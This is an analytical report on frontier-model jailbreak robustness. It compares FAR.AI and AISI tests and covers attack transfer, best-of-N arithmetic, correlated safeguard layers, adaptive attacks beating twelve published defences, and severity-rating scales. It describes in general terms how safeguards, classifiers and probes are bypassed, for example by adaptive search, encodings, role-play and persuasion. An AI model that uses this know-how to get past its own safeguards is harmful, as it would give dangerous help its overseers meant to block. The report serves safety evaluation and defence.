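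There is also good evidence that one attack can break several models, though mainly when it is transferred from a more robust model to a less robust one. In the 2025 competition, attacks that succeeded against the more robust models tended to work on the others. The organisers replayed 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which hadn't been in the contest. Within ten tries, most models failed in nearly all of the 44 settings. Because the organisers chose attacks that had already worked, these results show how useful a collection of proven attacks is, but they don't measure how often a new attack would transfer.

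FAR.AI's totals also imply a lot of overlap. Of the same 500 expert-guided combinations, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That adds up to 616, so at least 116 combinations were universal on both models, though not necessarily in the same field. None of them was universal on Fable 5 or Sol. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models. They were chosen for that reason, so they can't show how common such attacks are, but they confirm that success against a weak model may be poor evidence of success against strong ones.

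The claim that models fail for the same reason has the least support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* interprets the frequent transfer of attacks as a sign of shared weaknesses. The pattern was especially clear between models from the same developer, where shared weaknesses are plausible because a company probably reuses training methods and data. There is a simpler explanation for transfer between different companies' models. A weak model fails against many kinds of attack, so an attack that works on another model will often work on it too, even if the two have unrelated faults.

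If success on Grok were independent of success on Gemini, about 178 of FAR.AI's 500 expert-guided combinations would still work on both by chance (500 × 0.77 × 0.462). Only an overlap well above that would suggest a common cause, and even then, some combinations may just be better attacks in general. Timm and colleagues found that some individual techniques raised the success rate on both models in every field, while the effect of others varied by model and field. This suggests a mix of shared and separate weaknesses, at least in these two models, where they found universal jailbreaks.

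Google's record is some evidence against the idea that the same attacks work on several models because of a single cause that developers can do little about. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest of the 13 models to compromise in the early round of Gray Swan's competition. In the December tracker, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the hardest. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but going from last to first is a big change.

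The correct explanation matters to a company that uses one developer's model to monitor another's in the hope that the same attack won't work on both. Researchers could test the explanations by fixing a weakness in one model and checking whether the same change stops the same attacks on another.

### Why FAR.AI and AISI disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found one for cyber requests in every round of testing. The results are compatible because the two teams attacked Sol in very different ways.

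The most important difference is probably that AISI's experts could work out why an attack failed and change it. FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance, and if a combination failed on the first eight requests in a field, it was not tested further in that field. The adaptive methods that Timm and colleagues left out include an automated one from Davies and other AISI researchers.

AISI also had much more information because it had grey-box access, while FAR.AI used the same kind of connection as any paying customer. The feedback from grey-box access helps only testers who can adapt their attacks to it, so FAR.AI's static attacks would have done no better with live labels.

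It is harder to tell how much each of these contributed. Cisco's results suggest that adapting can matter a lot even for testers who presumably had no inside information, but live labels may also have saved AISI's testers a lot of time.

The teams also attacked different versions of the system. AISI's rounds came before the launch, while FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, with OpenAI's fixes in place. Those fixes probably explain little of the disagreement, because AISI had broken the system again after each earlier set of fixes.

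The tasks also differed. FAR.AI sent chat messages, sometimes with prewritten follow-ups, and graded the replies. AISI also tested whether its jailbreaks kept working while Sol carried out long hacking tasks. That extra test should have made AISI's job harder, so it can't explain why AISI succeeded where FAR.AI didn't.

The results for GPT-5.5 follow the same pattern. AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and FAR.AI later found none. OpenAI changed the safeguards between the two tests, so this comparison is imperfect too, but a second case makes it less likely that FAR.AI was just unlucky with Sol.

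The two results are useful for different threats. FAR.AI's is the better guide to an attacker who collects tricks from public forums, combines them and moves on if they fail. Sol and Fable 5 were far safer against that kind of attacker than Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. A well-funded group that can spend weeks studying how one system responds is closer to AISI's testers, and FAR.AI's zero is only weak evidence that such a group would fail.

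## Why passing a fixed set of tests predicts so little

A developer's test consists of a limited number of attempts, often using attacks chosen in advance. Attackers can make many more attempts, change their approach after each failure and stop as soon as something works. More attempts give more chances to succeed, so some of the gap between developers' and outsiders' results would exist even if every developer tested carefully and reported honestly. The rest depends on how models learn to refuse and on which attacks the developer tries.

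### Many attempts

Suppose a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent. The chance that it blocks 1,000 in a row is about 37% (0.999^1000), so an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 5,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some harmful requests are much harder to get answered than others. If 5% of requests succeed on 2% of attempts and the rest never succeed, the average block rate is still 99.9%, but 1,000 attempts at each request would get answers to only 5% of them. If a developer publishes only the average, readers can't tell this case from one where attempts are independent.

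Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, measured how much harmful requests differ in how often they succeed by randomly changing prompts and retrying them on five small open models. For one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, his fitted values imply that a typical request succeeded on about 1.2% of attempts, a fairly easy one on 7% and a fairly hard one on 0.2% (one standard deviation either way). The easy requests succeed early and the hard ones remain, so the overall success rate climbs more slowly than it would if all requests were equally difficult. Biroli's formula could predict results at 10,000 attempts from data on 100 or fewer, but it covers only blind retries and may not hold for frontier models.

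The number of attempts can also change which attack looks most dangerous. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that one attack can do worse than another on the first try but better after many. A developer that tries each attack only once could therefore focus on defending against the wrong one.

Attackers who learn from failures are harder to model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one automated attack, which revises its prompts step by step, got more than half of its successes at the first step (247 of 477 on Claude Fable 5, and 364 of 670 on its successor, Fable 5.1). By the third step, further revision added much less. We'd expect this if requests differ a lot in difficulty and the attack can't produce a really new approach. A person who can might do much better on later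 attempts.

Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker can make, but they don't make each attempt less likely to succeed. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the developer bans an account after 20 blocked attempts, each account gives the attacker only about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999^20 ≈ 0.02), and making 1,000 attempts takes 50 accounts. Bans are much less useful against someone who develops a jailbreak on another model and needs only a few attempts on the real target. They also depend on the developer noticing the attempts, and safeguards may not flag the one that succeeds.

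### What zero successes rule out

If a test makes n independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This 95% upper bound is the rate p at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance: (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n. FAR.AI used the same reasoning for its minimum cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 and Sol.

After 1,000 failed attempts, for example, the success rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 95% of the time. A clean result is therefore very weak evidence that the safeguard will withstand an attacker who tries as often as the tester did. To show with the same confidence that an attacker making 1,000 attempts has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the developer would need about 300,000 failed attempts and no successes.

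Cunningham and colleagues found one high-risk jailbreak for every 53,000 queries when they tested Anthropic's 2025 classifier design. If such jailbreaks were spread at random among the queries, a test with 10,000 queries would have turned up none about 83% of the time.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tried to get around this limit by estimating how likely each test query was to produce the harmful behaviour. The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, which let them forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. The method makes a small test much more informative about a very large number of similar queries, but presumably not about a new kind of attack.

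The 3/n bound has the same limitation, which is usually a bigger problem than the number of attempts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published attacks against ten models. Against GPT-5.1, the attacks succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but six never succeeded and one succeeded 94% of the time. A developer that tested only those six would have recorded zero successes, however many times it ran them.

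OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B looked much stronger, with an average attack success rate of about 9%. Half of the 30 attacks never worked on it, and only five succeeded at least 20% of the time, but one succeeded 82% of the time. A tester who picked five of the 30 attacks at random would have missed all five of the effective ones about 37% of the time. All 30 attacks had been published, so an attacker could have found the most effective one in the literature.

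### Layers that fail together

Three layers of safeguards that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent (0.1³), but 10% if they all missed the same attacks. The developer can't tell from the three separate scores which figure is closer to the truth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which stacked safety techniques reduce the chance of failure to one in ten billion, which also depends on the techniques failing independently.

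For two layers that check the same input, the share of attacks that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares each layer misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% and the correlation is 0.5, together they miss 5.5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. The second layer is still worth having, since it stops nearly half of what the first one misses, but it does far less than the independent calculation promises.

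Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, started from this formula and tested seven safeguards, including text filters, a separate classifier and two probes that read the model's activations. They attacked each one separately on two older open models, then compared which harmful requests got through. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. But when the team ran the same attack twice on a model with no safeguards, the two runs also succeeded on similar requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly more correlated than that.

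Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from the requests themselves. Some are easy to get answered whichever safeguard is used, and this explained 71% of the association for pairs that didn't include the separate classifier. This makes it harder for a developer to get independence by combining very different kinds of safeguards, because the same requests are easy to get past all of them. When the team attacked all seven safeguards together, the combination also let through more than their separate scores predicted, in every comparison with enough data to tell.

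Using models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a study of checks on the actions of AI agents, found correlated errors between judge models from different vendors. Similarly, Knight and Leveson showed decades ago that separately written versions of a program don't fail independently.

Still, the overlap varies, and it is fairly low for the probe and separate classifier in Anthropic's final design. Developers can measure the overlap by testing the layers on the same attacks, then choose layers with little overlap, but they also have to attack the complete system afterward.

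### The price of false alarms

A developer could stop nearly every jailbreak by blocking far more requests, but harmful requests are so rare that most of the blocked ones would be harmless. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about 99% of its flags will be mistakes, even if it catches every harmful request. It will flag about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one.

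The exact ratio depends on the assumed share of harmful requests, which developers rarely publish. Unless the real share is much higher than assumed, a general-purpose product can tolerate only a very low false-alarm rate. Anthropic's final classifier flagged about one request in 2,000. Under the same assumption, it would still flag 50 harmless requests for each harmful one.

Researchers often evaluate detectors at much looser settings than a company could use in a product. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares jailbreak detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5%, to match earlier evaluations, and at a stricter 1%. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, these rates produce about 5,000 and 1,000 false alarms for each harmful request. A detector that catches most jailbreaks at 5% may catch far fewer once a company lowers the false-alarm rate enough to sell the product.

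The false-alarm rate can also change with the traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their adjustable safeguards to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but the rate was different on other harmless text. Stacking made the problem worse. Based on the layers' separate results, the full stack should have refused 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Overlapping false alarms would have lowered the total, so the layers probably interfered with each other. Some of them change the prompt before the next layer checks it.

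False alarms also explain why developers don't ban people at the first flag. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a year would get one false flag on average. Banning users at the third flag would spare about 92% of these people if flags fell at random, while an attacker whose attempts all set off the classifier would be banned after three tries. In practice, some harmless users are flagged far more than others. A security professional may set off a cybersecurity classifier every day, so a strict policy often does the most harm to users with the best reasons to ask.

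### Why refusal training leaves gaps

The arithmetic so far assumes that each safeguard has weaknesses. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training has them.

They called one of them competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by breaking an apparently harmless instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. Safety training can't simply override the other two aims because, to keep the model useful, developers also penalise it during that training for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

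The other reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers much less. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form, such as an encoding, without having learned to refuse it in that form. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly safe from encoded requests because it couldn't decode them, but the more capable GPT-4 could decode them and sometimes answered.

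Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. When they altered two attacks to remove the conflict between objectives but kept a similar form, the success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6% for one attack and from 25% to zero for the other. This is fairly direct evidence for competing objectives. The evidence for mismatched generalisation is weaker, because they had to guess what the companies' safety training had covered.

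The results for Claude v1.3 show how misleading a fixed test can be. Claude resisted every role-play attack, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests, so a test made up only of role-play attacks would have given it a perfect score. But for each of the 32 requests that Wei and colleagues took from the companies' own red teaming, at least one of their 28 attacks worked. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role-play, so it had apparently learned to avoid the role-play format as well as harmful content.

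Later results mostly agree with this account. GPT-5.1's scores in *Jailbreak Foundry* range from zero to 94% depending on the attack, which is what we'd expect if training covered some forms of request and not others. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) report in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that one open model complied in five of seven harmful categories when familiar techniques were combined, and in one when a single technique was used. They tested only 70 prompts.

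Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger wouldn't close the gaps, and nothing since then contradicts that. But GPT-6 Astra's improvement against unfamiliar attackers suggests that better training narrows them.

The balance between the two causes may also be changing. The strongest attack on Fable 5.1 in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* was a form of persuasion that needed no revision. A modern company's safety training probably includes persuasive requests in ordinary language, so competing objectives seem to explain that attack better than mismatched generalisation does.

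Separate classifiers avoid the first problem, since nobody trains them to be helpful to the user, but they can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Probes seem to offer a way to achieve this with little extra compute, because they use the model's own activations. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a probe that, given an ordinary harmful prompt and a harmless one, ranked the harmful one higher 93% of the time. It blocked none of the attacks, because the search had found prompts whose activations looked harmless. Their probe was simple and ran on an old model, so Anthropic's may well be more robust, but the tested probe's score on ordinary prompts did not reveal this weakness.

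### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

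Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. RPO adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and Circuit Breakers trains the model on examples of attacks. The adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers.

The other ten target prompt injection. One of them, MetaSecAlign, also trains the model on attacks. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. They also succeeded in every case they tried against StruQ, another training method. Data Sentinel uses a hidden test phrase to check for injections. Its developers had reported that it missed almost none, but the team bypassed it every time.

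The table shows the remaining seven defenses, which the team tested on the same simulated office and travel tasks. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the model twice and compares its actions. The other four are filters. Each figure is the share of test scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

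| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
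| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

In the GPT-5 Mini columns, the fixed attack never worked, even with no defence. Anyone who tested a defence only with this attack could therefore have reported a perfect result even if the defence had no effect. *AutoDojo* (2026) found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where a fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without any defence.

PIGuard did best against the adaptive attack on Gemini, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%, so some of its apparent robustness may come from blocking too much.

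The comparison exaggerates the effect of adapting, because the adaptive attack had up to 800 queries in each scenario while the fixed attack was a single template. Some of the increase must come from the extra attempts, but they probably don't explain most of the difference on Gemini, where the successful searches typically needed only 13 to 46 queries. A fairer control would give a non-adaptive attacker 800 different prompts chosen in advance.

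Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants didn't know which defences they faced, if any, but they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the people's advantage came largely from their number and variety.

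The competition also showed that a defence can greatly reduce successful attacks and still be bypassed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. At that rate, 500 independent submissions would still have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success. On five of six models, participants succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it, perhaps because different people attempted the two versions.

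Later tests found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several of the same defences on a small model and got adaptive success rates of up to 50%, much lower than Nasr and colleagues found. In *AutoDojo*, the adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the fixed one, especially against weak defences. The result of an adaptive test therefore depends on the quality of the attack, and a low success rate may mean that the attack was poor.

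The 90% figure is also a poor guide to the safeguards around frontier models. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested single research defences, allowed the attacker plenty of computing power and sometimes revealed a filter's confidence score. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. People have spent thousands of hours adapting their attacks to Anthropic's classifiers and have found very few universal jailbreaks. Safeguards can do well in adaptive testing, and when they do, it is much stronger evidence of robustness than a good score on a fixed test.

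### Do developers just test too little?

A simpler explanation for the quick bypasses is that companies are in a hurry and don't test enough. If so, more testing of the same kind should find most of the jailbreaks that outsiders find later.

There is some evidence for this. Anthropic would have reported no successes if its 2025 public challenge had ended after five days. OpenAI could also have held back GPT-5.6 Sol until AISI completed a round without finding a universal jailbreak. The evidence is strongest for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed against attacks that FAR.AI assembled mostly from public sources. Their developers either hadn't run such attacks or hadn't fixed what they found.

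This explanation works much less well for the best-defended systems. OpenAI had already tested GPT-5.6 with a huge automated search and five weeks of hired testing. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for its two-stage classifier that the programme's participants had missed. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had defeated Anthropic classifiers that human attackers had fully broken only once in thousands of hours. The search took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. In both cases, a different kind of tester found what extensive earlier testing had missed. The new testers also put in a lot of effort, so these cases don't fully separate the effect of the kind of testing from the effect of the amount.

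More testing time would help, but with diminishing returns. By the 3/n rule, halving the upper bound on the success rate takes twice as many attempts with no successful jailbreak, and every change to the safeguards partly resets the count. The public can also match the amount of testing done before release very quickly. If a model has 100 million users and one in 100,000 of them spends four hours trying to break it in the first week, that is 4,000 hours, more than the total for Anthropic's public challenge. Many of those people will repeat each other's work, but together they will try a wider range of ideas than any team a company could hire.

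Too little testing is therefore a good explanation for failures against well-known attacks, and a company can fix that by testing more before release. With a system like Sol, delaying release by a few more weeks would probably have let OpenAI fix some jailbreaks but left others for outsiders to find. OpenAI would have gained more from those weeks by bringing in testers with new methods than by running its existing tests longer.

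## How to measure resistance from one model to the next

If testers take twice as long to break a developer's new model as they took to break the old one, the safeguards may have improved, the testers may have been less skilled, or the developer may have told them less about the system. Measuring progress requires changing only the model, which is difficult when attacks, testers and tools also change every few months.

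There are four main candidate measures of resistance. The table shows what each one requires, what can change its result while the safeguards stay the same, and how well it allows comparisons across years.

| Measure | What it needs | What moves it besides the safeguards | Comparison across years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate at a fixed number of attempts | Harmful requests, attacks and a grader | Choice of attacks, grader errors | Good while all three stay the same, but attacks age |
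| Time to jailbreak | Skilled testers, a record of all their hours, a threshold for success | Testers' skill, access, tools and experience | Poor, unless the same testers also attack an older model |
| Cost to find a jailbreak | A search procedure and a price list | Price of using the model, quality of the attack tools | Poor in dollars, better in number of requests |
| Severity | Experts who can compare the output with other tools | New models and tools, publication of the jailbreak | Poor by design, because the baseline moves |

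### Success rates and costs

The attack success rate is the easiest measure to repeat because a program can send the same attacks to a new model on the day it comes out. A published rate should come with the number of attempts and the grader's error rate, because grader errors affect strong and weak models differently.

The grader that Timm and colleagues used for FAR.AI's leaderboard counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If it made these errors equally often on every model, a model that never gave harmful help would score 2.3%. A model that gave it on 1% of attempts would score about 3% (0.01 × 0.764 + 0.99 × 0.023), and one that gave it half the time would score about 39%. So the grader would make the strongest models look weaker than they are and the weak ones look stronger. False positives could easily hide a real difference between two strong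 models.

Replacing the grader with a better one would also shift the scores, even if the models hadn't changed. The simplest solution is to keep all the models' old answers and regrade them with the new grader. MLCommons lists datasets, configurations and run logs among the records its jailbreak benchmark can provide for audits. A long-running series of tests would need to keep the models' answers too.

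MLCommons also reports a "resilience gap" between a model's ordinary safety score and its score under attack. The gap separates the effect of the jailbreak from the model's ordinary mistakes, but it can make an unsafe model look resilient. A model that already answers plain harmful requests starts with a lower score, so an attack can't reduce it as much.

The cost of a jailbreak is easier for the public to understand than a success rate, but it is less useful for comparing successive models because it also depends on prices and attack tools. If xAI halved the price of Grok 4.5, the cost of jailbreaking it by FAR.AI's method would also halve. Better tools have an even larger effect: on Grok 4.5, an attacker using FAR.AI's expert-guided combinations would need only about a twelfth as many tries as one using its random combinations. Testers can account for price changes by also publishing the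 number of requests, but the only way to account for better tools is to rerun the old ones on each new model.

### Different thresholds for "universal"

Time and cost depend on what the tester is looking for. This is usually a universal jailbreak, but testers define "universal" differently. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI accepted jailbreaks that worked on several examples, while UK AISI requires a jailbreak to keep working throughout a long project. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of requests in one field, so a jailbreak that works only for explosives can count as universal.

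Suppose a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on each request, independently of the others. It would pass FAR.AI's threshold on a set of 72 requests about four times in five. But it would have only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of working on all ten questions, the standard in Anthropic's first bounty. In a task with 50 exchanges, about ten would fail, so meeting AISI's standard would depend on whether the attacker could retry those ten and carry on.

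A model can therefore seem to get safer because testers have adopted a stricter threshold. Testers could avoid this by publishing each jailbreak's success rate in each field and whether it kept working throughout a long task. Readers could then apply the same threshold to old and new results.

### Searches that end without a jailbreak

Time to jailbreak is harder to measure because some testers run out of time before they find anything. Suppose ten testers get 20 hours each to find a universal jailbreak, and four succeed, after 3, 6, 9 and 15 hours. Their average is 8.25 hours, but this leaves out the 120 hours that the other six spent without success. The average also can't rise above the 20-hour limit, however strong the safeguards become.

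Dividing all the hours worked by the number of jailbreaks found gives a better estimate. The successful testers worked for 33 hours and the others for 120, a total of 153 hours for four jailbreaks, or about 38 hours per jailbreak. The estimate is still rough because it is based on only four successes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 140 hours.

The choice of method can make a much larger difference in practice. For the final version of Anthropic's classifiers, counting only the time spent on the successful search gives 30 hours per high-risk jailbreak, while counting everyone's work gives 1,736 hours.

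The 38-hour calculation assumes a constant rate of success, so a tester who has worked for 19 hours is as likely to succeed in the next hour as one who has just started. That assumption is wrong if testers learn. A tester who spends the first day working out how the safeguards respond may have almost no chance of success that day and a good chance the next.

The assumption also fails if testers try their best ideas first and then run out, or if they differ a lot in skill. In the example, four of the ten testers might be experts who succeed fairly quickly, while the other six would never find a jailbreak. Another 20 hours each would then produce no jailbreaks, though a constant rate predicts that two or three of the six would succeed.

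In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, the rate of successes probably wasn't constant, because all four came in the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of this would be about 0.7% ((2/7)^4). The participants may have been learning, or they may have shared ideas or worked longer hours as the deadline approached.

Hours from different kinds of test are therefore not interchangeable. At a rate of one jailbreak per 38 hours, 200 people working for one hour each would find about five, but they might well find none, because none of the ten testers in the example succeeded in under three hours.

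Evaluators can publish the share of testers who had succeeded by each hour, which doesn't require assuming any particular rate. In the example, this is 10% after 3 hours, 20% after 6, 30% after 9 and 40% after 15. If testers stop at different times, evaluators can use the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, which counts each person only for as long as they took part. The method assumes that those who quit were as likely to succeed as those who continued. This is doubtful for volunteers, because those who quit were probably making no progress.

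### Two scales for severity

None of these measures shows how much harm a jailbreak could do. Anthropic published a draft scale for this, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum published Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Both scales cover only cybersecurity and score four components. The Forum scores each of its four from zero to three.

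| Component | Anthropic's draft | Forum's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero if the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools; four if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences | Zero if existing models or tools do as well; three if the jailbroken model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability; higher as it covers more targets and tasks | Zero for one specific action or target; three for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
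| Ease of use | Low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries; high if it works on the first or second try | Zero if an expert has to steer it; three if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public | Zero if it takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure; three if anyone can look it up |

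Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The calculated level is a minimum, and the final rating can be higher if, for example, the jailbreak uncovered a serious unknown flaw in widely used software or the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness. The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity and the other two components under likelihood, then combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical.

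Adding the scores makes sense on a scale like Anthropic's, where each step stands for a several-fold increase. Adding steps is then like multiplying the underlying quantities, and risk is roughly the harm from an attack multiplied by its likelihood. But addition alone would give a useless jailbreak a high rating for being easy and public, so Anthropic stops scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain in the Forum's framework sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores.

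Two of Anthropic's examples show the range of its ratings. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic rates a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks as CJS-4, and an example of a common database attack, of the kind found in ordinary tutorials, as CJS-0.

The two scales measure capability gain from different starting points. Anthropic's top score requires output that would help an expert, while the Forum's requires the model to perform about as well as it would without safeguards. A weak model could fit the Forum's descriptions of both a three and a zero, because even without safeguards it might be no better than existing tools. The rule that useless jailbreaks don't count presumably decides the score, but the definitions would be clearer if they covered such cases.

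Kumari reports that the Forum planned to test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and invited comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* has no component for capability gain. Its score out of ten gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to the number of subjects the jailbreak can target, and 30% to the quality of the output. A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only on one model out of ten and one vendor out of five, would score 6.65, while one that worked equally well on every model would score 10. This is a reasonable way to measure how widespread a weakness is, but it could rank a jailbreak that gets textbook facts from every model above one that gets a new cyberattack from only the most capable one.

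### Rating the Fable 5 finding

Capability gain would determine the rating of the bypass that led to Claude Fable 5's suspension. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same work, which would make the capability gain zero. The bypass would then rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale and get the lowest rating on the Forum's, however easy it was to repeat. It would also score zero based on the facts that Katie Moussouris gave after reading Amazon's report.

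David Sacks, giving the administration's account, said the bypass gave access to Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. If so, capability gain would be at or near the maximum on both scales. Breadth would be too, because those capabilities include finding flaws as well as exploiting them. Ease of use is less clear, because Amazon's researchers asked for repairs to the code, which takes no skill in prompting, but had to turn the output into test scripts by hand.

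Ease of discovery is hard to score on Anthropic's scale. A technique gets the top score if it is so easy to find that it is effectively public, and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Amazon's technique arguably met both descriptions until accounts of it appeared in the press. But even with a zero for ease of discovery, the finding would probably still be in the upper half of the scale if Sacks was right about the rest.

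Anthropic and the administration described the same finding in ways that put it at nearly opposite ends of both scales. Amazon gave no public account to rate. A shared scale would have narrowed the argument without settling it. To justify a high rating, the government would have had to name a harmful task that the bypass made possible on Fable 5 and that other available models couldn't do.

Anthropic wrote its draft soon after the dispute, and the rule about zero capability gain leads to the verdict Anthropic had already reached. The rule is still sensible, since a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capabilities doesn't need an emergency response. But the result depends on which models the developer uses for comparison, so someone else should check that choice.

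### The moving baseline

Both scales compare a jailbreak with the tools that exist at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw discovered in 2021. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that finds it provides no capability gain.

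The baseline can also change quickly. In autumn 2026, Anthropic tested how often models could develop a complete exploit for Google's Chrome browser. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Mythos succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 50. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. On an internal test of another kind of exploit, Mythos succeeded 6% of the time and GLM-5.3 4%.

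When Fable 5 came out in June, a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's skill at writing exploits like these would probably have had a high capability gain. By autumn the gain would have been close to zero, even if Fable 5's safeguards had not changed, because attackers could download a model that wrote such exploits almost as well. Average severity could therefore fall every year without any improvement in safeguards.

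The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses the same choice for risk assessments in general. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline can change with events, but it may allow "risk creep", a rise in risk through a series of small steps. With jailbreaks, this could happen if every company excused its own weaknesses by pointing to the others' weaknesses. Each jailbreak would add nothing to what attackers could already do, even though the jailbreaks together would make dangerous help available everywhere.

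A developer deciding which jailbreaks to fix first needs the moving baseline to find the ones that help attackers now, but measuring progress from one model to the next requires a fixed baseline. Raters could score each jailbreak against both today's tools and a list of tools from a set date.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Capability gain also depends on how well the model works while jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five of Anthropic's Claude models, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice questions on science, mostly biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak and question set, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

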